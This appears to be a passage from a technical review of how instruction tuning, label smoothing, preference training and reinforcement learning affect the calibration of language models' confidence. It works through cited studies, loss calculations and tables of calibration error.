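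The Brier score is a stricter test, because a forecaster who knew nothing and gave every option 25% would score 0.188. When the answer was presented as the user's, the instruct models averaged 0.208 on the true/false question, 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 with phrases. Only the phrases did better than the uninformed forecast, and only slightly. The base models scored 0.163 on the true/false question.

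### Instruction tuning on its own

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of instruction tuning by training a base model, LLaMA-7B, themselves. They trained it for three epochs, or passes through the data, on either the GPT-generated Alpaca instruction set or one from OpenAssistant, a project in which thousands of volunteers wrote conversations. The OpenAssistant set contained 11,000 English instructions with responses. The researchers reduced the two sets to the same size for a fair comparison.

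Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm to calibration. With the OpenAssistant data, ECE on MMLU fell below the original model's after one epoch, then rose quickly in later epochs. Training on Alpaca with LoRA also improved calibration in the first epoch. Accuracy stayed roughly stable throughout. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the early gain came from the model learning to follow instructions, which is plausible because small base models handle the multiple-choice format badly. The later rise suggests that the damage comes from overfitting a small dataset, so two studies could get different results just because one trained for longer.

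Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to diversity. Alpaca's examples all derive from only 175 human-written tasks, and in a plot of the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. But the datasets also differ in who wrote them and in what style, which could also explain the result. An experiment that varied only diversity would be more convincing.

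Instruction tuning also worsens the calibration of newer base models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on Tulu 3, a large open mixture of instruction data. Calibration on MMLU worsened in all three families, but it worsened less with label smoothing, which changes the training targets.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other languages. They trained Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on instruction data in widely used languages and tested them on two translated benchmarks derived from MMLU: GlobalMMLU, with four options per question in 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, with up to ten options in 29 languages.

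After instruction tuning, average ECE rose in ten of twelve combinations of three models, two instruction sets and two tests. On GlobalMMLU, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.023 to 0.071 with one instruction set and 0.073 with the other, while accuracy improved by less than one percentage point. The ECE of Gemma 2 2B rose far more, from 0.051 to 0.317 and 0.185. ECE fell only for Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, where it went from 0.150 to about 0.13 with both instruction sets as accuracy rose from 24% to 28% and 31%.

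Yoruba, which was not in the instruction data, is a typical case. Instruction tuning raised the models' confidence on Yoruba questions but didn't change their accuracy.

The increase of about 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B is close to the 0.051 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for the released instruct version on the plain prompt, so instruction tuning could account for most of the increase from post-training in that model. This is weak evidence, however, because one test was in English and the other covered 42 languages, and Meta's instruction data differed from the researchers'.

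### Token and verbalised confidence after tuning

Instruction tuning can raise every form of a model's confidence and still improve the calibration of some of them. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base and released instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

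The ECE of token confidence was higher in the instruct version for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, it rose from 0.044 to 0.213 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.012 to 0.223 for Mistral. On ARC-Easy, it rose only from 0.080 to 0.085 for Llama. The ECE of verbalised confidence fell in six of the nine combinations, even though verbalised confidence rose in all nine.

On ARC-Easy, the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 were both right 82% of the time. The base model's average verbalised confidence was much too low at 49%, and the instruct model's was slightly too high at 90%. ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085 after instruction tuning. On MMLU, average confidence rose by a similar amount, from 48% to 92%, but the base model was right only 64% of the time and the instruct model 68%, and ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237. The instruct model's confidence was around 90% on both benchmarks,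 so its calibration depended mainly on how easy the questions were.

Proskurina and colleagues also asked whether models that become more confident explain their answers in less varied ways. They sampled five explanations for each answer and measured how much wording the explanations shared. In all nine combinations, the instruct model's explanations resembled one another more than the base model's did. On CommonsenseQA, this held when they compared only questions that both versions answered the same way and cut the explanations to equal length. The variety of word pairs within the explanations sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

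None of these changes consistently tracked calibration. They still matter to anyone who treats repeated samples as independent evidence, because explanations that share more wording may also share more errors. The study measured wording, not whether final answers agreed, so it doesn't show that sampled confidence also rises.

### Evidence against a uniform effect

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense state the common view that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) tested how much this depends on how calibration is measured. They compared base and instruct versions of models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

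They measured confidence in three ways. Two used the text of each option, taking either the sum of its token scores or the lowest score. The third used the option's letter. They measured calibration error with ECE and with static calibration error (SCE), which includes the probabilities of the options the model did not choose.

With ECE and summed scores, some instruct models, such as OLMo 7B on HellaSwag and Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions of MMLU, were better calibrated than their base versions. But when Oh and Hwang applied SCE to the same cases, the error rose or hardly changed. SCE did fall in four cases, by between 1% and 6%, when they used the lowest token score. When they combined option letters with SCE, the error rose for every model on every task. They consider this combination the strictest because letters avoid the problem of options that share much of their wording. Their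 paper is therefore only a partial dissent, since the improvements found with one measure tend to disappear under another.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, had models sort 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories. The instruct version had a higher ECE than the base version in five of eight pairs and a lower one in the other three. For Qwen2.5 7B, ECE fell from 0.173 in the base version to 0.066 in the instruct version, whereas Proskurina and colleagues found a large rise for the same model on MMLU.

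The way the models answered may explain the difference. They wrote the category name as free text, and Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the whole text as confidence. This probability is lower when a model might have phrased the same answer differently. An instruct model that reliably writes only the category name loses less probability to other phrasings. That would improve calibration if the base model was underconfident, but its ECE alone can't show whether it was. Ganesh and colleagues describe this confidence measure as approximate and sensitive to the length of the category name.

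Fine-tuning on a single task also has mixed effects, at least on how well confidence ranks a model's outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models separately on translation, reading comprehension and GSM8K, and tested twelve confidence scores on each. Its measure of calibration is closer to a measure of discrimination, since it is 1 when confidence ranks the outputs perfectly by quality and 0 when the ranking is random. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either. Scores based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, and scores based on agreement between samples tended towards underconfidence. A model can thus become overconfident without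 getting worse at separating good answers from bad ones.

### Is it better to ask the model?

If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, one alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, which had all undergone RLHF, this verbalised confidence in a free-form answer was better calibrated than the model's own probability for that answer. Results for Llama 2 70B Chat were mixed. The paper estimated the probabilities from ten samples per question, so it compared verbalised confidence with sampled confidence, although later papers cite the result as a win over token confidence.

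The 2026 results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the instruct models' ECE was far higher for percentages than for answer letters. Much of the conflict comes from which answers the researchers scored. *Just Ask for Calibration* asked for confidence only in the answer the model had given, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for every option, including those the model would have rejected.

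Suppose a model answers four-option questions and picks the right option 80% of the time. When asked for its confidence, it writes 90% for its chosen option and 70% for each of the other three. Its token probabilities are 0.95 for the chosen option and 0.05 in total for the others. If only chosen answers are scored, the ECE is 0.10 for the written percentages and 0.15 for the token probabilities, so the percentages are better calibrated. Scoring all four options reverses this result for the same model and answers, because the other three options are each right only about 7% of the time. The ECE is then about 0.50 for the percentages and 0.075 for the token probabilities.

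The score on chosen answers is the relevant one for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model's answer. Tan and colleagues measured it for three instruct models on five question sets, and verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than token confidence in 13 of the 15 combinations. Proskurina and colleagues also scored only the chosen answer, but verbalised confidence was not better than token confidence in any of their combinations, so the design difference can't fully explain the conflicting results.

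The question format probably accounts for some of the remaining conflict. Proskurina and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, while four of the five sets that Tan and colleagues used had free-form answers. Tan and colleagues calculated the token confidence of a free-form answer by averaging the probabilities of all its tokens. Many of those tokens are easy to predict once the answer has begun, which raises the average even when the answer is wrong. Verbalised confidence was better in 11 of the 12 free-form combinations. On MMLU, both studies found that token confidence was better for Llama 3.1 8B, but their results differed for Qwen2.5 7B.

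## Why does supervised fine-tuning make models overconfident?

Log loss rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy on the training data. After a few passes over a small fine-tuning set, a model gets nearly all of that data right, so the loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%. The model is then overconfident on new questions, where it still makes mistakes. This applies to both instruction tuning and fine-tuning on a single task because they use the same objective.

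Pre-training also uses log loss, but on a large, varied body of text that the model sees about once. Each passage is new when the model predicts it, so misplaced confidence raises the loss. Similar passages also continue in different ways, so the best prediction usually spreads probability over several tokens. A fine-tuning set is far smaller, developers often train on it several times, and each instruction usually has only one accepted response. Once the model has memorised those responses, any remaining uncertainty adds to the loss.

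### How the margin grows

A choice between two options shows the effect in numbers. Let the margin m be the logit of the model's chosen option minus the logit of the other, so that its confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). On a training question that the model gets right, the log loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls with every increase in m and never reaches 0. A wrong answer costs m more than a right one. If the model is right on a share a of unseen questions and has the same margin on all of them, its average loss there is

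log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (1 − a) · m

Suppose the model gets every training question right and 80% of unseen ones.

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on unseen questions | ECE on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Raising the margin from 2 to 4 cuts the training loss from 0.127 to 0.018. On unseen questions, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where confidence equals accuracy. At a margin of 4 it is 0.82, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving both options 50%. Accuracy stays at 80% throughout, because a larger margin doesn't change which option gets the higher probability. A developer who uses accuracy to decide when to stop training therefore won't see that the loss on unseen questions is rising.

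Huang and colleagues offer another explanation in their 2025 work on label smoothing, citing a mathematical bound on how much calibration can worsen on unfamiliar data. The bound is looser when a model's internal features overlap more, and earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. However, a looser bound allows for a larger calibration error without showing that one occurs.

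### Examples the model already knows

If growing margins cause overconfidence, training examples that the model can already answer should be the most harmful, because their margins start growing immediately. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They started from the instruct version of Llama 3 8B and sorted the multiple-choice science questions in OpenBookQA by whether the model already knew the answers.

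They gave the model each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples. They called a question known if the model's most likely answer was right in all ten prompts, and unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in 160 random samples. They left out the questions in between, built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known, and fine-tuned the model on each with LoRA.

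Calibration worsened as the share of known questions in the training data rose, both on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other question sets. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to worsen calibration. Accuracy showed no clear trend. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. When it trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

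After 600 steps, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the model trained on known questions, which had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions. The known-question model's average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers. The two-way calculation doesn't predict the difference in AUROC, since multiplying every margin by the same number would leave the ranking of answers unchanged.

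The calibration result also held for Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and for full fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B, so it is not specific to LoRA. But many of the "unknown" multiple-choice questions are likely ones the model consistently got wrong rather than guessed at, because a model guessing among four options would probably be right in some of its attempts. Training on these questions directly penalises misplaced confidence, and some of the benefit may come from that instead of from new knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw the same trend on open-ended medical questions, where a model can easily fail every time because it doesn't know the answer.

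Removing known examples does not reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

### New facts and wrong answers

An older concern was that the risk in fine-tuning data comes from facts the model doesn't already know. In the 2021 essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Leo Gao argued that training a model to imitate people causes miscalibration because those people may know more than the model does. A model that copies confident statements it has no basis for may learn to make such statements in general.

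*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. It introduced the sorting method that Wang and colleagues later used, and applied it to short factual questions such as where a person was born. Each training set had 6,142 questions, with varying shares of known and unknown facts.

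The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts had barely reduced accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything, and accuracy had fallen further when the training set contained more unknown facts.

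With only unknown facts in the training set, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. With only well-known facts, overall accuracy hardly changed, from 40.5% to 40.0%. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear fit:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all examples)

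Training on known facts therefore looks safe in Gekhman and colleagues' study but harmful in Wang and colleagues'. Both findings can hold because the first concerns accuracy and the second concerns the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose that after training on known facts, a model is right 40% of the time with an average confidence of 65%, and that after training on unknown facts instead, it is right 26% of the time with an average confidence of 35%. Training on unknown facts leaves the model less accurate but also less overconfident, with a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 25.

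The length of training also matters. Wang and colleagues tracked confidence for 600 steps, while the damage Gekhman and colleagues found came late, once the model had memorised the new facts. Confidence on unknown examples should also grow too high at that stage, according to the margin calculation. Neither study measured this, but *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that after a model learns a new fact, the probability of the answer's tokens rises even in unrelated contexts. New facts may therefore help calibration only while the model is still learning them.

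Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and further training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. It got about 36% of the full set right, down from 43%, because it withheld some answers that would have been correct.

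### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training target so that the loss stops rewarding ever larger margins. Ordinary fine-tuning sets the target for the right token at 100%. Label smoothing takes a small share β of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K possible tokens. The loss for one token becomes

−Σₖ [(1 − β) · yₖ + β / K] · log pₖ

where pₖ is the model's probability for token k, and yₖ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others.

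With two options and β = 0.1, the targets are 95% and 5%. The loss on a training question that the model gets right is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + 0.05 · m, where m is the margin. The loss is 0.227 at a margin of 2, reaches its minimum of 0.199 at 2.94, and rises to 0.218 at 4. Minimizing this loss therefore doesn't push the margin beyond 2.94, where confidence is 95%. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, up to a constant, the extra term in the loss penalizes the average distance between the highest logit and all the logits.

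Three base models were fine-tuned on three instruction sets, with and without smoothing at β = 0.1. The table shows ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

| | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

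ECE fell in all nine combinations, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. The cap on the margin can't fully explain the improvement. In a language model, K is the vocabulary size, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2, so β = 0.1 caps the right token's probability at about 90%. After training on Tulu 3 with smoothing, Gemma 2 2B answered 53% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.020, so its average confidence must have been within two percentage points of 53%, far below the cap. The likely explanation is that margins are smaller on unseen questions than on memorised ones, and limiting their growth on the training data keeps them small on other data.

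Smoothing helped much less in the smaller Llama 3 models, which have 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a large vocabulary combined with a small hidden size, which is the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. They prove that this combination limits how far a model can concentrate its probability on one token. Smoothing can only correct overconfidence, so it helps less in a model that cannot become as overconfident.

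Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has a small hidden size and an even larger vocabulary, yet it benefited most. Huang and colleagues argue that its "softcapping", which squeezes logits into a fixed range, allows a small model to become overconfident. This part of the theory is unconvincing, because smaller logits should make probabilities less concentrated.

Smoothing also improves calibration in languages absent from the instruction data. In a 2026 multilingual study, Huang and colleagues found that it reduced the ECE of Gemma 2 2B trained on OpenHermes from 0.317 to 0.044 on GlobalMMLU. The gains were small for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-ProX, where ECE fell from 0.159 to 0.153 with OpenHermes and from 0.163 to 0.148 with Tulu 3. The base model's ECE on that test was already 0.143.

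Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, adds a smoothing penalty only to training examples whose log loss is below a threshold, because a low loss suggests that the model already knows the answer. They update the threshold during training, so an example that the model doesn't know at first gets the penalty once the model has learned it.

On five multiple-choice tasks, plain fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B gave an ECE between 0.095 and 0.205. CogCalib with label smoothing reduced this to between 0.020 and 0.089, with no loss of accuracy on any task. Wang and colleagues report an average reduction of 57% over all the tasks they tested with this model. With full fine-tuning, the method also reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.298 to 0.131.

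One variant, which penalises low entropy instead of smoothing the labels, was sensitive to the strength of the penalty. On ARC-Challenge, its ECE was 0.072 at a strength of 0.1 but about 0.16 at 0.075 and 0.125, hardly better than plain fine-tuning.

When Wang and colleagues smoothed the labels of every example, accuracy declined, which they attribute to the model learning less from examples it did not already know. Huang and colleagues saw almost no decline, possibly because they trained on broad instruction sets rather than single tasks.

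### Fine-tuning on fifty examples

Overconfidence should be worst when the training set is tiny, because a model can memorise it almost immediately. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on small datasets with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights don't change. Their main model was Flan-T5 Large, which has 783 million parameters and was already instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned it on 50 examples for most tasks and put three examples in the prompt for in-context learning.

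On SST-5, a dataset of film reviews rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, in-context learning and fine-tuning were both about 50% accurate. ECE was 0.183 with in-context learning and 0.403 after fine-tuning. Average log loss rose from 1.23 to 3.20, although it varied widely between runs. Assigning equal probability to all five options would give a log loss of 1.61. These results match the margin calculation, in which accuracy stays the same while confidence and loss on unseen data rise. Li and colleagues stopped training early to limit overconfidence, but they chose the stopping point by task performance, which is a poor indicator of it.

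The same happened on RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 88% with in-context learning and 89% after fine-tuning, while log loss rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The paper also reports ECEs above 0.8 for this task, but a model this accurate at choosing between two options can't have a calibration error that large on its top answers, so log loss is the safer measure here.

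Fine-tuning improved calibration on some tasks that the model had probably not seen in its earlier training. When the task was to recognise what a bank's customers wanted, ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.011 and the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, rose from 40 to 80. With 800 training examples of sentences from party manifestos, ECE fell from 0.476 to 0.201. These results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that new material harms calibration less than familiar material does. On hate speech detection, however, ECE rose from 0.271 to 0.354 even though performance improved.

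More training data also improved both performance and calibration on SST-5. In a larger Flan-T5 model with 2.85 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave better calibration than in-context learning. But Li and colleagues used LoRA only for this larger model, so the improvement could come from the model's size, LoRA or both.

In-context learning is not reliably calibrated either, with an error of 0.476 on the manifestos. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) still treats calibrating it as an open problem, although it describes one newer model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as reasonably well calibrated.

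If fine-tuning mostly inflates margins, temperature scaling should correct much of the overconfidence, because it divides every margin by the same number. In single runs by Li and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of fine-tuned models from 0.431 to 0.080 on SST-5 and from 0.395 to 0.054 on hate speech. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the ECE only from 0.112 to 0.099 on OpenBookQA. A temperature that lowered average confidence to match accuracy would probably have done better, so their comparison may understate how well temperature scaling works.

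## What do preference training and reinforcement learning add?

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually make a model more confident, because its expected reward is highest when it always gives its most promising answer, even when that answer is doubtful. Some studies find that this makes calibration much worse than instruction tuning alone does, while others find almost no additional effect. Brief further training with log loss can undo much of the loss of calibration.

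### Why rewards favour certainty

Suppose a model faces a group of questions that it can't tell apart. Each has two possible answers, and the first is right on 60% of the questions. Let q be the probability the model gives to the first answer. The expected log loss is lowest when q is 0.6. If the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

0.6 · q + 0.4 · (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 · q

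which is highest when q is 1. This makes the model more useful in one respect, since a single sampled reply is right 52% of the time when q is 0.6 and 60% of the time when q is 1. But the probability no longer shows that the answer is doubtful.

In RLHF, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model stops q short of 1. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence of the new model from the starting one. If the starting model is calibrated and gives the first answer a probability of p, the best q satisfies

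log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1) / β

| How often the first answer is right | Best q for log loss | Best q for reward | Best q for reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 1 | 0.99 |

With β = 1, the answer that is right 60% of the time would get a probability of only 0.65. How overconfident the model becomes therefore depends partly on β, which developers choose.

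Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several responses to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of eight responses are right, each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training moves probability towards the right responses until all eight are right and every advantage is 0. A model that is right 98% of the time on a question still makes at least one error in 15% of groups of eight, so training keeps moving probability towards the right responses even when the model is already very confident.

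Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the structure of this kind of training leads to overconfidence. Their proof shows that, unless the objective also rewards variety, a model that puts all its probability on a single correct response is optimal. They state that every optimal model does this, but a model that splits its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. In either case, the model has complete confidence in the right answer. That is harmless on the training questions, but becomes overconfidence on similar questions that the model gets wrong.

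### Why the DPO loss keeps falling

DPO has no explicit reward, but its loss also favours extreme probabilities. Let Δ measure how far training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as the change in the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^(−βΔ))

This is the curve from the earlier margin calculation, with βΔ in place of the margin, so it keeps falling and never reaches 0. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that its slope is negative at every finite Δ, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap.

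If people disagreed about a pair and the data recorded every vote, the loss would have a minimum. If 60% of the votes went to one response, the minimum would be at βΔ = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. With β = 0.1, Δ would be about 4.1, so two responses that began equally likely would end at odds of about 58 to 1. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term preference collapse for a model favouring a response more strongly than people do. They found that models trained this way also concentrate their probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is right.

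The loss alone doesn't guarantee this, because preference pairs are whole responses that may differ in tone or detail rather than in facts. *The Alignment Paradox* tested the link by training the instruct version of Mistral 7B on 3,000 preference pairs for ten epochs. Between the first and last epochs, the gap between the model's two highest logits grew from 3.61 to 4.51. ECE on factual questions rose from 0.282 to 0.410, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

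The researchers then capped βΔ at 3.8, or lower where the starting model was uncertain. The gap between logits grew only from 3.60 to 3.77 and accuracy stayed at 47.6%, but ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. Growing margins therefore seem to explain only part of the increase in ECE.

### From base model to reinforcement learning

The best-known example of lost calibration is GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI gave the model's ECE on part of MMLU as 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. This comparison covers all of OpenAI's post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

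Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1, allows a finer comparison because its developers released a copy after each training stage. *The Alignment Paradox* tested the 8-billion-parameter copies on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The first two rows of the table are shares of all questions, and the third is calculated from them.

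| | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 6.49% | 13.25% | 21.29% | 24.62% |
| Confident and wrong | 0.28% | 1.16% | 2.79% | 3.83% |
| Share of confident answers that are wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| Entropy of the first token | 3.63 | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.94 |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong only about tripled. The rest of the increase came from the model being confident on more questions, 28% at the end compared with 7% at the start. For someone who relies on every answer above the threshold, the error rate among those answers matters more. Instruction tuning accounts for a little less than half of the rise in that rate, and DPO and RLVR together account for the remainder.

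Even 13% isn't clear proof of overconfidence, because the threshold applies to the average probability per token, not the probability of the whole answer. These answers are about three tokens long, and three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a whole answer a probability of 0.86. The falling entropy of the first token is separate evidence that each stage concentrated the model's probabilities, but entropy doesn't measure whether those probabilities match accuracy.

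The paper's figures also contradict each other, so they should be read with caution. In one table, accuracy is lower in the instruct version of all five model pairs, and falls from 55.3% to 45.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. In another, the same model's accuracy rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA, the two sets that make up the first table's total. The number of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model is 38, 23 or 63, depending on the table. The paper's main result, that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35, depends on small base counts like these. The steady rise across the Tulu 3 stages is more credible than any exact ratio.

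Repeated sampling didn't expose most of these errors. In ten new replies to each question that an instruct model had answered confidently and wrongly, 68.4% of the errors recurred as the same wrong answer. An entropy score based on the meaning of sampled replies had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruct models, little better than guessing.

### Why studies disagree about each stage

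A second sequence, from Mistral 7B to the Zephyr assistant, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *The Alignment Paradox*, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after instruction tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. Most of the initial fall came from a change of style. The instruction-tuned model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" and "official" kept its average probability below the threshold for a confident answer. Confident right answers also fell, from 13% of questions to 0.4%.

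To avoid this problem, the researchers also measured the first token alone. Its entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after instruction tuning and to 0.70 after DPO. But the DPO model's replies were 29 to 41 tokens long, so the first token may often have been an opening word rather than part of the answer. If so, the low entropy would show only that the model tends to begin its replies the same way.

The earlier comparison of related Mistral models by Nakkiran and colleagues avoids both problems because it used sampled confidence, which doesn't depend on wording. The DPO version was still worse calibrated than both the base model and the version with only instruction tuning, which is stronger evidence that DPO worsens calibration.

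Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did almost no further harm to calibration. They started from a LLaMA-7B model they had already trained on Alpaca for three epochs. They then trained a reward model on responses ranked by GPT-4 and ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for another three epochs. ECE was not significantly higher than in the instruction-tuned model, and it did not worsen as reinforcement learning continued.

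RLHF may have had little effect on calibration because training on Alpaca had already damaged it, so RLHF had less room to make it worse. If a model's confidence in its answers is already 98%, further training can add at most 0.02 to its ECE unless its accuracy falls. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, which may have kept the changes small. Their experiment shows that RLHF need not add much to existing overconfidence, but not that it would leave a well-calibrated model unharmed.

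*Know When You're Wrong* offers a more controlled comparison, although it too started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three copies of the instruct version of Qwen3 4B on the same data for 1,600 steps, one each with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. They measured token confidence on seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label. For free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

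| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but both methods lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Higher accuracy explains most of the improvement in ECE. After GRPO, accuracy rose by 0.024 and ECE fell by 0.028, about as expected if an overconfident model kept the same confidence and got more answers right. The results therefore show that reward training did not fix the overconfidence, but they don't show that reward training made it worse.

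Post-training doesn't always result in poor token calibration. Among the other models in the same paper, GLM-4 9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks, while Gemma 3 4B's ranged from 0.154 to 0.357.

### Confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers commonly train them with RLVR. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way, using GRPO on mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. It rose less than confidence did, presumably because the model also solved more problems.

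A model with uniformly high confidence could still give right answers slightly more of it than wrong ones. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested this kind of ranking rather than calibration. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

- The SFT copy learned from correct solutions by a larger reasoning model.
- The RL copy used GRPO with a reward for right answers.
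- The third copy used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

They measured confidence just before the reasoning began, by how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens. This confidence should be higher on problems that the model goes on to solve. Its average AUROC was 0.594 in the starting model, 0.644 after distillation, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after RL. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the RL model was usually more confident on problems it failed. Reversing its scores would give 0.680, higher than any of the other models, so the signal still contained information about difficulty. But the measure depends on a single token, so it may reflect how the model usually opens a solution more than any estimate of its chances of success.

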